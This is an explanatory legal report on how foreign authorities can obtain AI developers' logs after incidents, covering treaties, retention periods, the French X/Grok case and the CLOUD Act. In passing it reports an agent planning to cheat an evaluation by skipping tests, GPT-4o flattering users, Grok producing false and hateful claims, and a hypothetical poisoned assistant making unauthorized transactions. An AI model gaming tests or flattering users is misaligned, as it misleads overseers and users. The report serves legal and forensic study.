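# Mutual legal assistance treaties and the CLOUD Act as precedents for obtaining logs from a foreign AI developer after a serious incident

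## What investigators need from an AI developer, and why a border stops them

Under a mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT), the authorities of one state gather evidence for a criminal investigation in another. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, confirms that US orders cover data a company stores abroad, and it allows agreements under which foreign governments can send orders directly to American companies. These are the main routes by which one government obtains data held by a company in another country, and both were designed for police and prosecutors.

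A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and people use those systems almost everywhere. When a system contributes to a death, a fraud or a power grid failure, the records needed to explain what happened may belong to a company in another country. British Columbia faced this problem when it sought records from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A regulator (a public body that oversees compliance with a law and has its own powers to demand information) can write and send such a company an order in an afternoon, but if the company ignores it, the regulator cannot send officers to its offices.

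### Making a rule and enforcing it

International law distinguishes a state's jurisdiction to prescribe from its jurisdiction to enforce. The first is its authority to make rules for people, things and events. The second is its authority to make someone comply, for instance by searching premises or seizing machines.

A state's power to make rules extends well beyond its border. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (2024), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, sets out the conventional view that a state may regulate conduct abroad if it has a genuine connection to that conduct, and that a substantial effect at home can be enough. The legal scholar Cedric Ryngaert, in *International jurisdiction law*, is more cautious about relying on effects alone in criminal law, because a person abroad may be unable to foresee which country's law applies. He also describes how the EU and the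 United States both attach rules to the sale of goods or services in their own territory. EU data protection law reaches American technology companies in this way. A country could likewise require anyone who sells an AI service there to keep logs and hand them over after an accident.

A state may have rules for conduct abroad but lack the right to enforce them there. In *The Case of the SS "Lotus"* (1927), a dispute between France and Turkey after a collision at sea, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another state" unless some rule permits it. A treaty can provide that permission. Without one, Ryngaert notes, a state may have to rely on cooperation for its rules on conduct abroad to have any effect.

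It is less settled how far this applies to an order sent by email. Ryngaert sees the strict territorial limit coming under pressure in cyberspace. Andrew Keane Woods, writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that no doctrine of deference to foreign sovereigns forbids foreign production orders, which are binding orders to hand over documents or data. If Woods is right, the regulator may well be entitled to send its order, but it can still enforce it only against what is within its reach, such as a local office, money in a local bank or permission to sell to local customers. A company with none of these can ignore the order until an authority in its home state decides to help.

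### What the records reveal

The records investigators need, called developer logs here, include much more than chat transcripts. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) identify which records are relevant to which causes of an incident. By "agent" they mean an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on the world, such as by browsing, buying or running code. The table below draws mainly on their list. Its entries for staff records reflect *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), which calls for monitoring to preserve the organizational context of an incident as well as the technical context.

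| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| User conversations | What the user asked and what the system answered; whether outside text, such as a malicious web page, redirected the system |
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions to the model at the time |
| Reasoning traces | The intermediate text a model writes before it acts, including false assumptions and plans |
| Agents' tool calls | Which actions the agent took or attempted, and what each tool returned |
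| Safety classifier flags | Whether an automated filter marked the exchange as dangerous, and when |
| Human review notes | Who at the company looked at a flag, and what they decided |
| Model version and change records | Which system was running, and whether a recent update introduced the fault |
| Evaluation results | What the developer had measured about the danger beforehand |

Transcripts alone often don't show what caused an incident. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations because its system prompt had been changed. A few weeks earlier, an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI itself could only hypothesize that training changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the flattery in combination. An investigator with a million flattering conversations but no change records would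 have had little chance of working that out.

Reasoning traces are valuable to investigators but need careful interpretation. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose trace clearly showed it planning to cheat an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code. They also cite research in which the written reasoning did not match the process that produced the answer.

They recommend that developers store complete inputs and outputs by default, for both the model and the software around it, along with times, anonymized user and session identifiers, location data and the exact model version. Developers would keep these records longer once an investigation looks likely, and would start with a longer retention period where agents handle money or view material about weapons. They would also keep a change log for every new version. For severe incidents, the paper also proposes secure access to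 the model itself, so that investigators can rerun the event. These are only recommendations, and Sidhu and colleagues found no standard set of monitoring requirements across the field, so an investigator cannot assume that a given record exists.

### Who can collect what, and what disappears first

The value of a record also depends on who can get it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts investigations by the investigator's level of access. Full ("white-box") access includes the model's weights (its trained parameters) and its training data. Partial ("grey-box") access includes the logs, prompts and tool traces of one deployment. An investigator with only outside ("black-box") access can observe the system's inputs and outputs, and needs the developer's cooperation for anything more. The paper's typical outside investigator is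 a regulator who arrives after the incident.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented case. A financial advice firm deploys another company's AI assistant, which over several weeks steers clients toward a fraudulent product and finally makes an unauthorized transaction. The developer can trace the behavior with high confidence to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data, the material used to adapt the model. The firm can show that a suspicious document in the assistant's reference store does not reproduce the behavior by itself, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator can show that the assistant behaves harmfully, but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in what someone fed it. It then learns that the developer has already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not yet tested their method on a body of real investigations, so the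 confidence levels are illustrative. Still, the case shows why a regulator would need a cross-border legal channel to get better than outside access.

The same paper ranks AI evidence by how quickly it vanishes, in nine layers:

1. the working memory of the AI chips, which the next request may overwrite
2. the full text presented to the model, which usually disappears with the request unless someone logs it
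3. network traffic and tool calls in transit
4. the memory of the host computers
5. the logs of requests and responses
6. the store of reference documents, which changes as people edit it
7. agents' saved traces and memory
8. the model's weights
9. the training data and its history

The information in the first four layers disappears before any legal request can arrive, so the law can help only by requiring developers to log it beforehand. The weights and training data last much longer and often explain the most, but they usually stay with the developer, where the people who were harmed cannot reach them. In practice, a foreign regulator will mostly be trying to get the records in the middle of the list, especially the request logs, and how long it has depends on the developers' own deletion schedules.

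### How long developers keep the logs

The leading American developers publish how long they keep user data. OpenAI's developer documentation gives the periods for its API, the interface through which businesses build on its models, and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives those for its chatbot. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes its periods in *How long do you store my data?* for consumers, *How long do you store my organization's data?* for businesses, and *Covered Models* for its most capable systems. Google publishes its periods in the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), *Abuse monitoring* for users of the Gemini API, and the Google Cloud documentation.

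| Service | Ordinary period | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal duties |
| OpenAI, API | Abuse-monitoring logs up to 30 days | Some features store data until the customer deletes it; approved customers can have zero retention |
| Anthropic, consumer Claude | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Flagged chats up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 |
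| Anthropic, API | Up to 30 days | The same periods for flagged material; zero retention by agreement |
| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos models from version 5 | At least 30 days | Temporary zero-retention option for eligible Fable customers |
| Google, Gemini Apps | 18 months by default; temporary chats 72 hours | Chats that human reviewers have read, up to 3 years |
| Google, Gemini API | 55 days | |
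| Google Cloud, ordinary Google models | No routine abuse log; flagged prompts up to 90 days | Many large customers exempt by contract |

Suppose an AI agent causes serious harm on September 1, 2026, and nobody alerts the developer. A temporary Gemini chat may be gone by September 4. Ordinary API logs at OpenAI and Anthropic expire by October 1, and those of the Gemini API by October 26. Even the prompts that Google Cloud's filters flagged expire by November 30. A request that reaches the company on December 1 comes too late for all of them. A formal incident report filed on the fifteenth day, the latest the EU AI Act allows for most serious incidents, would leave only 15 days before a 30-day log expires. If the harm builds up over weeks, as in the case of the financial assistant, the earliest conversations may expire before anyone notices a problem.

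All these companies reserve the right to keep data longer for legal reasons, and Anthropic's flagged chats from that September could survive until 2028. But the longer retention periods mostly depend on the developer's own filters having flagged the exchange. If the filters missed a conversation, the developer deletes it on the ordinary schedule, even though an investigator would want to examine a missed warning. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were operational incidents, so the figure is only a hint of how often safety filters miss something.

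Some business accounts leave far fewer records because they have zero data retention, under which the developer does not keep prompts or answers once it has processed a request. Anthropic withdrew this option for its most capable models on June 9, 2026, explaining in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks become visible only across many requests. On August 19, OpenAI took the opposite approach and offered zero data retention for its frontier models. Axios reported the split in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI described a system that looks for patterns across requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI receives only a signal with the category and severity of the problem. It was also developing a version in which it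 would store the content but the customer would hold the encryption keys, so an order to OpenAI would yield text that its staff cannot read.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that business customers would be able to keep monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. If a bank in Toronto deploys an Anthropic agent and holds the logs, a Canadian regulator may be able to get the conversations without asking anyone in California. Anthropic would still hold the change records and evaluation results.

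Storing data locally does not guarantee that a log exists. OpenAI lets business customers keep their content in places such as Canada, Japan or the United Kingdom only if they have first obtained zero retention or a related setting called modified abuse monitoring. Both settings exclude nearly all customer content from the abuse-monitoring logs.

### Keeping data and handing it over

Because logs may soon be deleted, investigators can first use a preservation request, which asks or orders a company to keep data while they seek a production order. Only the production order obliges the company to hand the data over.

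The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI shows the gap between preserving data and obtaining it. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats and API content that it would normally have deleted within 30 days. The duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025. According to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI still held some data from April to September in secure storage, and as of October 22 it was refusing to turn that data over to the newspaper or the court. The order did not affect zero-retention customers, because there was nothing to preserve. It also came from a court in OpenAI's own country, whose authority over the company was not in doubt. A foreign regulator needs an equivalent way to stop deletion within about 30 days.

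Investigators can often obtain non-content data under a lower legal standard than content. Content is what someone said or what a system generated. Non-content data is information about the exchange, such as account names, times and network addresses. OpenAI's contracts similarly distinguish "customer content" from "system data", which includes account details and usage statistics. Safety flags are hard to classify because OpenAI describes its classifiers' outputs as metadata derived from customer content, yet a flag for planned violence reveals a good deal about what the user wrote.

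### Three reasons to ask

Investigators may want the same logs to punish a crime, enforce a regulation or learn the cause of an incident. Their aim affects which records they need and determines which legal channels they can use.

In the case of the financial assistant, the police would want to know who poisoned the training data. They would need account details and messages that tie a person to the act, in a form a court will accept. A financial regulator would ask whether the companies had the controls the law requires, so the safety flags, review notes and evaluation results would matter more to it than who the culprit was. An accident investigator might not blame anyone. Ezell and colleagues borrow their approach from aviation, where investigators trace the causes of an accident from the final error back to the organization behind it. For that purpose, the change records and a chance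 to rerun the model may matter most.

A single incident can lead to criminal, regulatory and accident investigations, and all of them may need the same conversation log. Mutual legal assistance treaties, however, exist for criminal investigations. The police can use them to request the log, but the regulator and the accident investigator may have to find another legal route.

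## How a treaty request works, and the French request about X and Grok that the United States refused

When French police want a conversation log from an AI company in San Francisco, they can use France's mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States. They must ask their own government to send a request to the American government, which then asks an American judge to order the company to hand over the log.

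### The path of a request

Each state in such a treaty names a central authority, the office that sends and receives requests. The American one is the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Criminal Division's Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021) describes how that office handles requests from abroad. Funk (2014), in *Mutual Legal Assistance Treaties and Letters Rogatory*, explains the law behind them to federal judges. If someone in Lyon used an AI agent to empty other people's bank accounts, a request for the log would go through these steps:

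1. The French investigator writes a request that names the investigating authority, the suspected offenses, the evidence sought and its purpose.
2. The French justice ministry sends the request to the Office of International Affairs.
3. The Office checks it against the treaty and US law. If facts are missing, it goes back to the French with questions.
4. An attorney at the Office, or a federal prosecutor, drafts an application to a court. If the application is for a search warrant, an FBI agent swears to the facts.
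5. A federal judge decides whether to issue the warrant or order.
6. The FBI serves a warrant on the company, and the company produces the records.
7. FBI contractors remove anything the warrant does not describe.
8. The Office sends what remains to the French ministry, which passes it to the investigator.

The procedure is slow, but it ends with a US court order, which the company cannot ignore the way it might ignore a letter from Lyon.

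Since 2009 the Office has been able to make these applications itself in Washington. At the time of the audit it still referred many requests for electronic evidence to the federal prosecutors for Northern California, the district where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. Those prosecutors had only two people working full time on foreign requests, and they had 331 such cases in 2020, up from 283 in 2015.

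The filtering in step 7 protects people whose messages have nothing to do with the case. It also limits the investigator to what the warrant described. If the Lyon thefts happened because a web page had misled the agent a week earlier, but the warrant covered only the day of the thefts, the French police would never see the relevant log entry.

### Probable cause and dual criminality

A request for content must show probable cause, meaning specific facts that make it probable that the place to be searched contains evidence of a crime. For records about a customer's use of a service, prosecutors can seek a d-order, which requires them to show only reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to the investigation.

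Foreign investigators often fail to show probable cause on the first attempt. The inspector general's auditors surveyed 63 current and former staff of the Office. Some said that even sophisticated partners often needed at least one more round of questions. One wrote that many countries asked for content but could meet only the standard for a d-order, not the one for a warrant. Another said that foreign authorities often supplied too few facts because they wrongly believed an American government attorney could order documents to be produced without a judge.

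The Lyon police might succeed because they know that someone stole money, and bank records may tie the theft to one account on the AI service. Someone investigating a power grid failure may have no suspect and may need the logs to find out whether a crime occurred.

The developer's change records and evaluation results may be easier to get. They are the company's own business records, and a US court can order a company to produce business records without probable cause. The investigator still has to know that the records exist and describe them well enough for an order.

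Dual criminality means that the conduct under investigation must be a crime in both countries. Some US treaties require it generally, some only for searches, and others hardly at all. But a US statute separately allows a judge to issue a search warrant for a foreign authority only if the conduct would be punishable by more than a year in prison under US federal or state law had it happened in the United States.

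Theft and fraud pass that test easily. A death caused by gross negligence may also pass, depending on the facts. A developer's failure to report an incident on time, or to keep the logs a foreign AI law requires, probably would not, even if the foreign state treats it as a crime. A prosecutor investigating that failure might still get business records under a treaty with no dual criminality condition, but would struggle to get the conversations.

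### When a state may refuse

A state can still refuse a request that meets all these standards. US treaties typically let a state refuse help with a political or purely military offense, or when helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. The 2003 EU–US mutual legal assistance agreement supplements the bilateral treaties between the United States and EU members. Its Article 13 preserves such grounds for refusal and also mentions *ordre public*, the basic principles of a state's legal order.

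The phrase "essential interests" gives a government wide discretion to refuse a request. In *Djibouti v. France* (2008), the International Court of Justice considered France's refusal to hand over its file on the death of a French judge, Bernard Borrel, in Djibouti. A French investigating judge had objected that the file contained intelligence documents. The Court held that a state must act in good faith when it refuses a request, but accepted that the French reason fell within the treaty. It faulted France only for failing to give Djibouti that reason.

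A prosecutor whose request fails has even less recourse than Djibouti had, because only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice. In practice the remedy is diplomatic. The prosecutor's government can ask for consultations, narrow the request or retaliate by slowing its own replies.

### How long it takes

The published estimates of delay are old and measure different things. In 2013, a presidential review group on intelligence estimated that the United States took about ten months on average to answer a request. A year later, the Council of Europe committee that oversees the Budapest Convention on cybercrime found that response times of 6 to 24 months were normal among its member states. The inspector general's figures cover only the FBI's part of the process.

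| Source of the figure | Period | What it measures | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential review group | 2013 | Average US response to a request | About 10 months |
| Council of Europe committee | 2014 | Usual response among states in the convention | 6 to 24 months |
| DOJ Office of the Inspector General | Before fiscal year 2015 | FBI's average before it had a dedicated unit | 12 to 18 months |
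| DOJ Office of the Inspector General | December 2016 to May 2020 | FBI's average per item of assistance, with a dedicated unit | About 4 months |

The drop from over a year to four months is an improvement. But a single request may contain several items, and the French drafting, the Office's review and the court application all add time.

According to the audit, requests waited because the Office had long given foreign requests a lower priority than American cases, and some sat untouched for years. In 2013 Latvia's prosecutor general held a press conference to complain. The Justice Department began a reform in 2015, and the Office set up one team for electronic evidence and another for other incoming requests. Pending requests had risen from about 4,500 in fiscal year 2013 to nearly 6,300 by February 2016. They fell to about 3,800 by May 2018 and then generally rose again until mid-2020.

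Staffing was the main weakness. The Office considered 120 to 150 cases per attorney manageable, but in April 2021, 27 of the 28 attorneys on the two teams had more than that. New requests had grown by nearly 70% between fiscal years 2014 and 2020. The Office hired 80 people between the middle of fiscal year 2018 and the end of fiscal year 2020, but lost 79 over the same period. The department also spent $3.57 million on a new case-tracking system that it never finished.

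Small bottlenecks also mattered. In 2018, referrals to Northern California fell partly because the FBI's San Francisco office had no agents available to help. One supervisor had to approve every search warrant application from the electronic evidence team, though the Office had permission to appoint a deputy.

All these figures predate the US–UK executive agreement, which lets British investigators send many orders straight to American companies. But unless the process has become several times faster, a treaty request cannot reach an AI developer before its 30-day logs expire, so the investigator needs a preservation request first. Under the Budapest Convention, France and the United States each keep a contact point open around the clock for urgent help. US law lets the government require a communications or data-storage provider to preserve records for 90 days, with a further 90 days on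 request. The two periods total about six months, well short of the ten-month average of 2013.

### Whether a regulator may use the treaty

The treaties exist for criminal investigations, but Funk notes that requests can also cover some civil matters connected with a criminal case. He adds that the EU–US agreement provides for assistance to administrative agencies, and names the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers.

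Article 8 of the agreement requires a state to help the other side's national administrative authority if that authority has specific legal power to investigate the conduct and is doing so with a view to prosecuting it or referring it to prosecutors. The requested state may also choose to help local authorities on the same conditions. Article 8 does not apply if the authority expects that no prosecution or referral will follow. Requests still normally go through the central authorities.

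A financial regulator investigating the thefts in Lyon might well qualify, because it could expect to refer a fraud to prosecutors. A regulator checking whether an AI developer had adequate safety controls probably would not, if the worst outcome was an administrative fine. An accident investigator whose only aim is to prevent the next accident would fit the treaty's purpose even less. It is unclear whether the European Commission, which supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under EU law, counts as a national authority.

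French law could help a regulator meet the condition. Public authorities in France that learn of a serious offense in the course of their work must report it to the prosecutor, so a regulator that suspects a crime can truthfully say it expects to refer the case. That doesn't help if the conduct breaks a safety rule without being a crime, and the regulator cannot falsely claim to expect a prosecution in order to make a treaty request.

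A regulator may also be able to use evidence that the police request. Article 9 of the same agreement lets the receiving state use the evidence in administrative proceedings directly related to the criminal investigation. For any other purpose, it generally needs the sending state's consent unless the evidence has already become public. If the Lyon police obtained the agent's logs, the financial regulator could probably use them in a case about the same thefts. An AI regulator would probably need American permission to use them in a general review of the developer's products.

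### Letters rogatory and Section 1782

The older alternative is a letter rogatory, a request from a court in one country to a court in another. It can serve civil and administrative proceedings as well as criminal ones. But no treaty obliges the receiving court to comply, and Funk describes the process as slow and cumbersome, so prosecutors treat it as a last resort. It also usually requires formal proceedings to have begun, which makes it hard to use while investigators are still trying to find out what happened.

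Section 1782 of Title 28 of the US Code offers a more direct route, because any "interested person" may apply to a federal court without going through a central authority. The court may order a person or company in its district to produce documents or testimony for use in a proceeding before a "foreign or international tribunal".

| Route | Who can ask | Kind of case | Who decides in the United States |
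|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty request | Government authorities, usually prosecutors | Criminal investigations; some regulators' inquiries expected to lead to one | The Office of International Affairs, then usually a judge |
| Letter rogatory | A foreign court or tribunal | Criminal, civil or administrative proceedings, usually after they begin | A judge, as a courtesy between courts |
| Section 1782 application | A foreign tribunal or any interested person | Proceedings before a foreign tribunal, including some that have not yet begun | A judge, who has wide discretion |

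In *Intel Corp. v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004), the US Supreme Court decided that a regulatory case could qualify. The chipmaker AMD had complained to the European Commission that its rival Intel was breaking competition law, and wanted the Commission to see documents Intel had produced in an American lawsuit. The Commission declined to ask for them, so AMD itself applied to a federal court in California.

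Intel argued that the Commission was an investigator and that no proceeding was pending. The Supreme Court ruled for AMD on both points. It held that the Commission counted as a tribunal when it acted as a first decision-maker, with power to issue a ruling that European courts could review. The proceeding did not have to be pending or imminent, as long as a ruling was within reasonable contemplation. AMD also did not have to show that it could have obtained the documents under European rules.

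An AI regulator that can issue binding decisions, subject to appeal in court, has a fair argument that it resembles the Commission. The argument is weaker for an accident investigator who publishes findings but doesn't decide anyone's rights or duties. The Supreme Court made this distinction clearer in *ZF Automotive v. Luxshare* (2022), when it limited the statute to governmental or intergovernmental bodies that adjudicate.

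The judge may still refuse an applicant who qualifies. The Supreme Court told judges to consider whether the company is already a party to the foreign case, whether the foreign body wants American help, whether the applicant is trying to get around foreign limits on gathering evidence, and whether the request is too burdensome. In AMD's case, the Commission had told the Supreme Court that it did not want the documents. When the case returned to California, the lower court denied AMD's application in full.

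A regulator that applied on its own behalf would at least avoid AMD's problem, because it would clearly want the evidence. But the courts took about three years to reject AMD's application. A regulator would do better to ask for the developer's own records than for users' chats, since the Stored Communications Act generally bars the providers it covers from giving content to foreign governments.

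### The French investigation of X and Grok

A recent French case shows what can happen when a government objects to the investigation itself. It concerns X, Elon Musk's social network, and Grok, the chatbot that his company xAI built into X.

On January 12, 2025, the Paris prosecutor's office (2025) received reports from a member of parliament and a senior official alleging that X's algorithm was being used for foreign interference. In July it gave the investigation to the gendarmerie, a national police force. The office listed two suspected offenses by an organized group, which were altering the operation of a data processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one.

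That month French authorities also asked for the kind of records that would matter after an AI incident. According to X, they demanded access to its recommendation algorithm and real-time data about all user posts, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*. Bloomberg's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says* (2026) likewise dates the request to July. X called the investigation politically motivated and refused.

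Prosecutors then noticed that X's reports of suspected child sexual abuse material in France had fallen by 81.4% between June and October 2025, after X changed its detection tool. In response, they widened the investigation in November to include complicity in possessing and distributing such material, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercrime Unit of Paris Prosecutors Raid Elon Musk's X Offices in France*. They also began investigating Grok, which had written in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection. Holocaust denial is a crime in France. Later Grok posts acknowledged the error. Around the new year, Grok produced a large number of sexualized images of real women and children at users' request, and French authorities said they would investigate those too.

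On February 3, 2026, officers searched X's premises in Paris in the presence of Europol, the EU's police agency. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) announced the search the same day. It also summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on April 20, and called X employees to appear the same week.

In March, French authorities alerted the US Justice Department and the SEC to a possible crime against investors, according to Petrequin (2026) in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"*. They suspected that someone had deliberately stirred up the deepfake scandal to raise the value of X and xAI before a planned stock market listing. These tips were separate from the requests for help that the Justice Department then turned down.

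### The refusal

On April 18, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Office of International Affairs had sent the French justice ministry a two-page letter refusing to help. Abu Sultan reported for Reuters that day that the letter was dated Friday, which was April 17, while Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* gives April 18. April 17 is more likely, because Reuters names the weekday and April 18 is the day the Journal's story appeared. Both accounts rely on the Journal's report, which Reuters could not immediately verify.

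The Office gave two main reasons. It wrote that the French were using criminal law to "regulate a public square for the free expression of ideas and opinions", contrary to the First Amendment of the US Constitution, which protects speech. It also called the case politically charged and accused the French of "wrongfully regulating through prosecution" how a social media company runs its business.

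The second reason matters more for AI incidents, because it could apply to a company whose product had nothing to do with public debate. French prosecutors had given it some support. When they summoned Musk, they said the interviews would let the executives explain what compliance measures they planned, and that the ultimate aim was for X to comply with French law. A regulator would describe its work in much the same way. The treaty is for criminal cases, so the Office could cite those words as evidence that the French were trying to regulate X.

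Sultan and Hummel's *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* reports that the Paris prosecutor's office responded that it had no knowledge of the letter, that the French constitution guaranteed the independence of the judiciary, and that the investigation could continue whether or not the executives appeared. The office may not have received the letter yet, since the letter was addressed to the ministry.

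### What the French had asked for

According to Brussels Signal, the Office rejected multiple French requests, including efforts to compel interviews with Musk and X executives. An xAI official thanked the Justice Department for rejecting an attempt to make "our CEO and several employees" sit for interviews. None of these accounts mentions a treaty request for logs, source code or other records. The earlier demand for X's algorithm and post data went to the company, and nothing suggests the Office was ruling on it.

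A request for records could have a different outcome from a request for interviews. A US court can compel a witness to attend, but Funk notes that a witness questioned in the United States keeps the constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Musk could have refused to answer incriminating questions even if the Office had helped. A corporation has no such right under US law, so xAI could not have withheld its logs on that ground. An order for records can also be carried out without foreign police questioning a prominent executive.

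A request for records would have been harder in another respect, because to get users' messages the French would have needed probable cause and conduct that amounted to a serious crime in the United States. They might have met both conditions for some of the child abuse material, but almost certainly not for Holocaust denial, which the First Amendment generally protects. The allegation that X had unlawfully altered its own algorithm also has no obvious American equivalent.

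No judge considered any of this, because the Office stopped the requests before they reached a court.

### What France did without American help

Musk and Yaccarino did not appear on April 20. On May 6 the Paris prosecutor opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. The next day the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) published a statement listing nine groups of offenses, including complicity in possessing child abuse images, spreading sexual deepfakes, Holocaust denial with Grok's help, and processing personal data without adequate security. Many countries would leave the data security offense to a data protection regulator.

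The office asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and its holding company under formal investigation. If any of them failed to answer a summons, the judges could issue a warrant with the same effect as formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Such a warrant could make travel to France risky, but French officers could not execute it in Texas or California, and it would not by itself bring any logs to France.

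The standoff had not ended by late August. Noude (2026) reported in *Elon Musk* that Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was about to publish a book calling for Musk to be charged.

France has had more leverage over people who are in the country. In August 2024 its police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, when he landed near Paris. Noude writes that Telegram had been ignoring French investigators' official requests. Uren (2026) points out in *Musk Snubs French Authorities* that the comparison is limited, because Durov is a French citizen and Musk has the backing of an American government that shares his outlook. If an AI developer's executives and servers stay outside France, French police can act on little besides its local office.

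Uren expects EU regulation to matter more than the criminal case. In December 2025 the European Commission had already fined X 120 million euros for breaking transparency rules, partly because X did not give researchers access to data. The Commission can open such a case without American cooperation.

### How far the refusal generalizes

One refusal doesn't show that the United States will no longer help foreign investigators who pursue its AI companies. X is a social network that also hosts a chatbot, its owner is politically prominent, and the French case started with claims about how it ranked political speech. The refused request was apparently for interviews. If a French prosecutor asked for one user's chats after an AI-assisted theft, the Office would have much less reason to see the request as an attack on free expression or on an American business.

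But the French case also included matters on which the two countries broadly agree. Distributing child sexual abuse material is a serious crime in the United States, and since 2025 federal law has punished people who knowingly publish many kinds of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. The Office could have helped with those allegations and refused the rest, but as far as the reports show, it did not separate them. A prosecutor investigating an AI incident would therefore be wise to keep a narrow request about a death or a fraud separate from any wider complaint about a chatbot's answers about politics.

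Cases are harder when the developer is the suspect. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to commit violence, and a foreign prosecutor wants the safety flags, review notes and change records to decide whether the company was criminally negligent. The company could argue that the chatbot's answers are speech and that the prosecutor is trying to regulate its design decisions through criminal law. Both arguments appeared in the April letter. A regulator that works through a prosecutor to meet the conditions of Article 8 would be especially vulnerable to the second argument.

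The United States has also opposed regulatory action against X. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) announced on September 24 that the United States had applied to support X and Musk before the EU's General Court. X and Musk want the court to annul a December 2025 decision that the European Commission made using its own regulatory powers. Both episodes involve the same company and owner, so they are weak evidence of how the Office would treat a request about OpenAI or Anthropic. They do suggest that a foreign authority in conflict with X would gain little by bringing a regulatory case instead of a criminal one if it still needed US help to get the records.

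## The Microsoft Ireland dispute and the rule that control of data matters more than its location

In December 2013, American drug investigators got a warrant for a Microsoft email account, then learned that the emails were in Ireland. Foreign police often find that the data they need from American companies is stored in another country, but here both the investigators and the company were American.

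### The emails in Dublin

A federal court in New York issued the warrant under the Stored Communications Act (SCA). This 1986 law limits when communications and data-storage companies may disclose their users' data and sets out how the US government can compel disclosure. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Microsoft Corp.* (2018), a magistrate judge found probable cause and ordered Microsoft to produce whatever it had in its "possession, custody, or control".

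Microsoft complied in part by handing over the records it kept in the United States, such as the name, telephone number and network address attached to the account. The emails were stored only in Dublin. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains that Microsoft usually stored mail in the data center nearest to where the user claimed to live. The company did not dispute that it could retrieve the emails from computers in the United States, but it argued that the SCA gave a US court no power over data in Ireland.

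The two sides disagreed about where the search would take place. An American court's order to search a server in Dublin looks like enforcement on Irish soil, which international law forbids without Ireland's permission. The government's view was that the court was ordering an American company to fetch files it controlled and deliver them in New York, which arguably compels action only at home. The trial court accepted that view and held Microsoft in civil contempt, on terms the two sides had agreed. In July 2016 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed, relying on the presumption that US statutes apply only inside the country unless Congress says otherwise. Ireland told the courts that it would consider a treaty request promptly.

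The ruling made a user's protection depend on the country he gave when signing up, so a drug dealer in Brooklyn who claimed to live in Dublin might have put his email beyond the reach of a US warrant. In *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), the US Department of Justice complained that some providers then refused orders for data on foreign servers even when Americans had committed the crime in the United States. The ruling also limited what foreign police could obtain, because a US order issued on a treaty request could not reach a server abroad either.

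The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal on February 27, 2018. Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor asked whether the Court should leave the problem to Congress, which already had a bill before it. On March 23 Congress passed that bill, the CLOUD Act, as part of a large spending law. The government obtained a new warrant under it, and on April 17 the Court declared the case moot without deciding whether the 1986 law applied to data stored in Dublin.

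### What § 2713 requires

The first part of the CLOUD Act added § 2713 to Title 18 of the US Code. Section 2713 requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose the customer communications and records it possesses or controls, whether they are inside or outside the United States. If the section covers an AI developer, which is debatable, a US preservation request would protect a log that would otherwise be deleted after 30 days, whether it is stored in Frankfurt or Oregon.

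The provider must also be subject to US jurisdiction, which is easy to show for a company headquartered in California. For a foreign company that sells to Americans over the internet, the Department of Justice says jurisdiction depends on how far the company has directed its business at the United States. The law therefore has some reach over European and Chinese companies with many American customers.

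Whether a parent company controls data held by its foreign subsidiary depends on the facts. The explanatory report to the Budapest Convention treats a company as controlling data abroad if it can freely arrange, from its home country, for the data to be produced. The CLOUD Act does not require anyone to decrypt data, so it would not help where only the customer holds the encryption keys.

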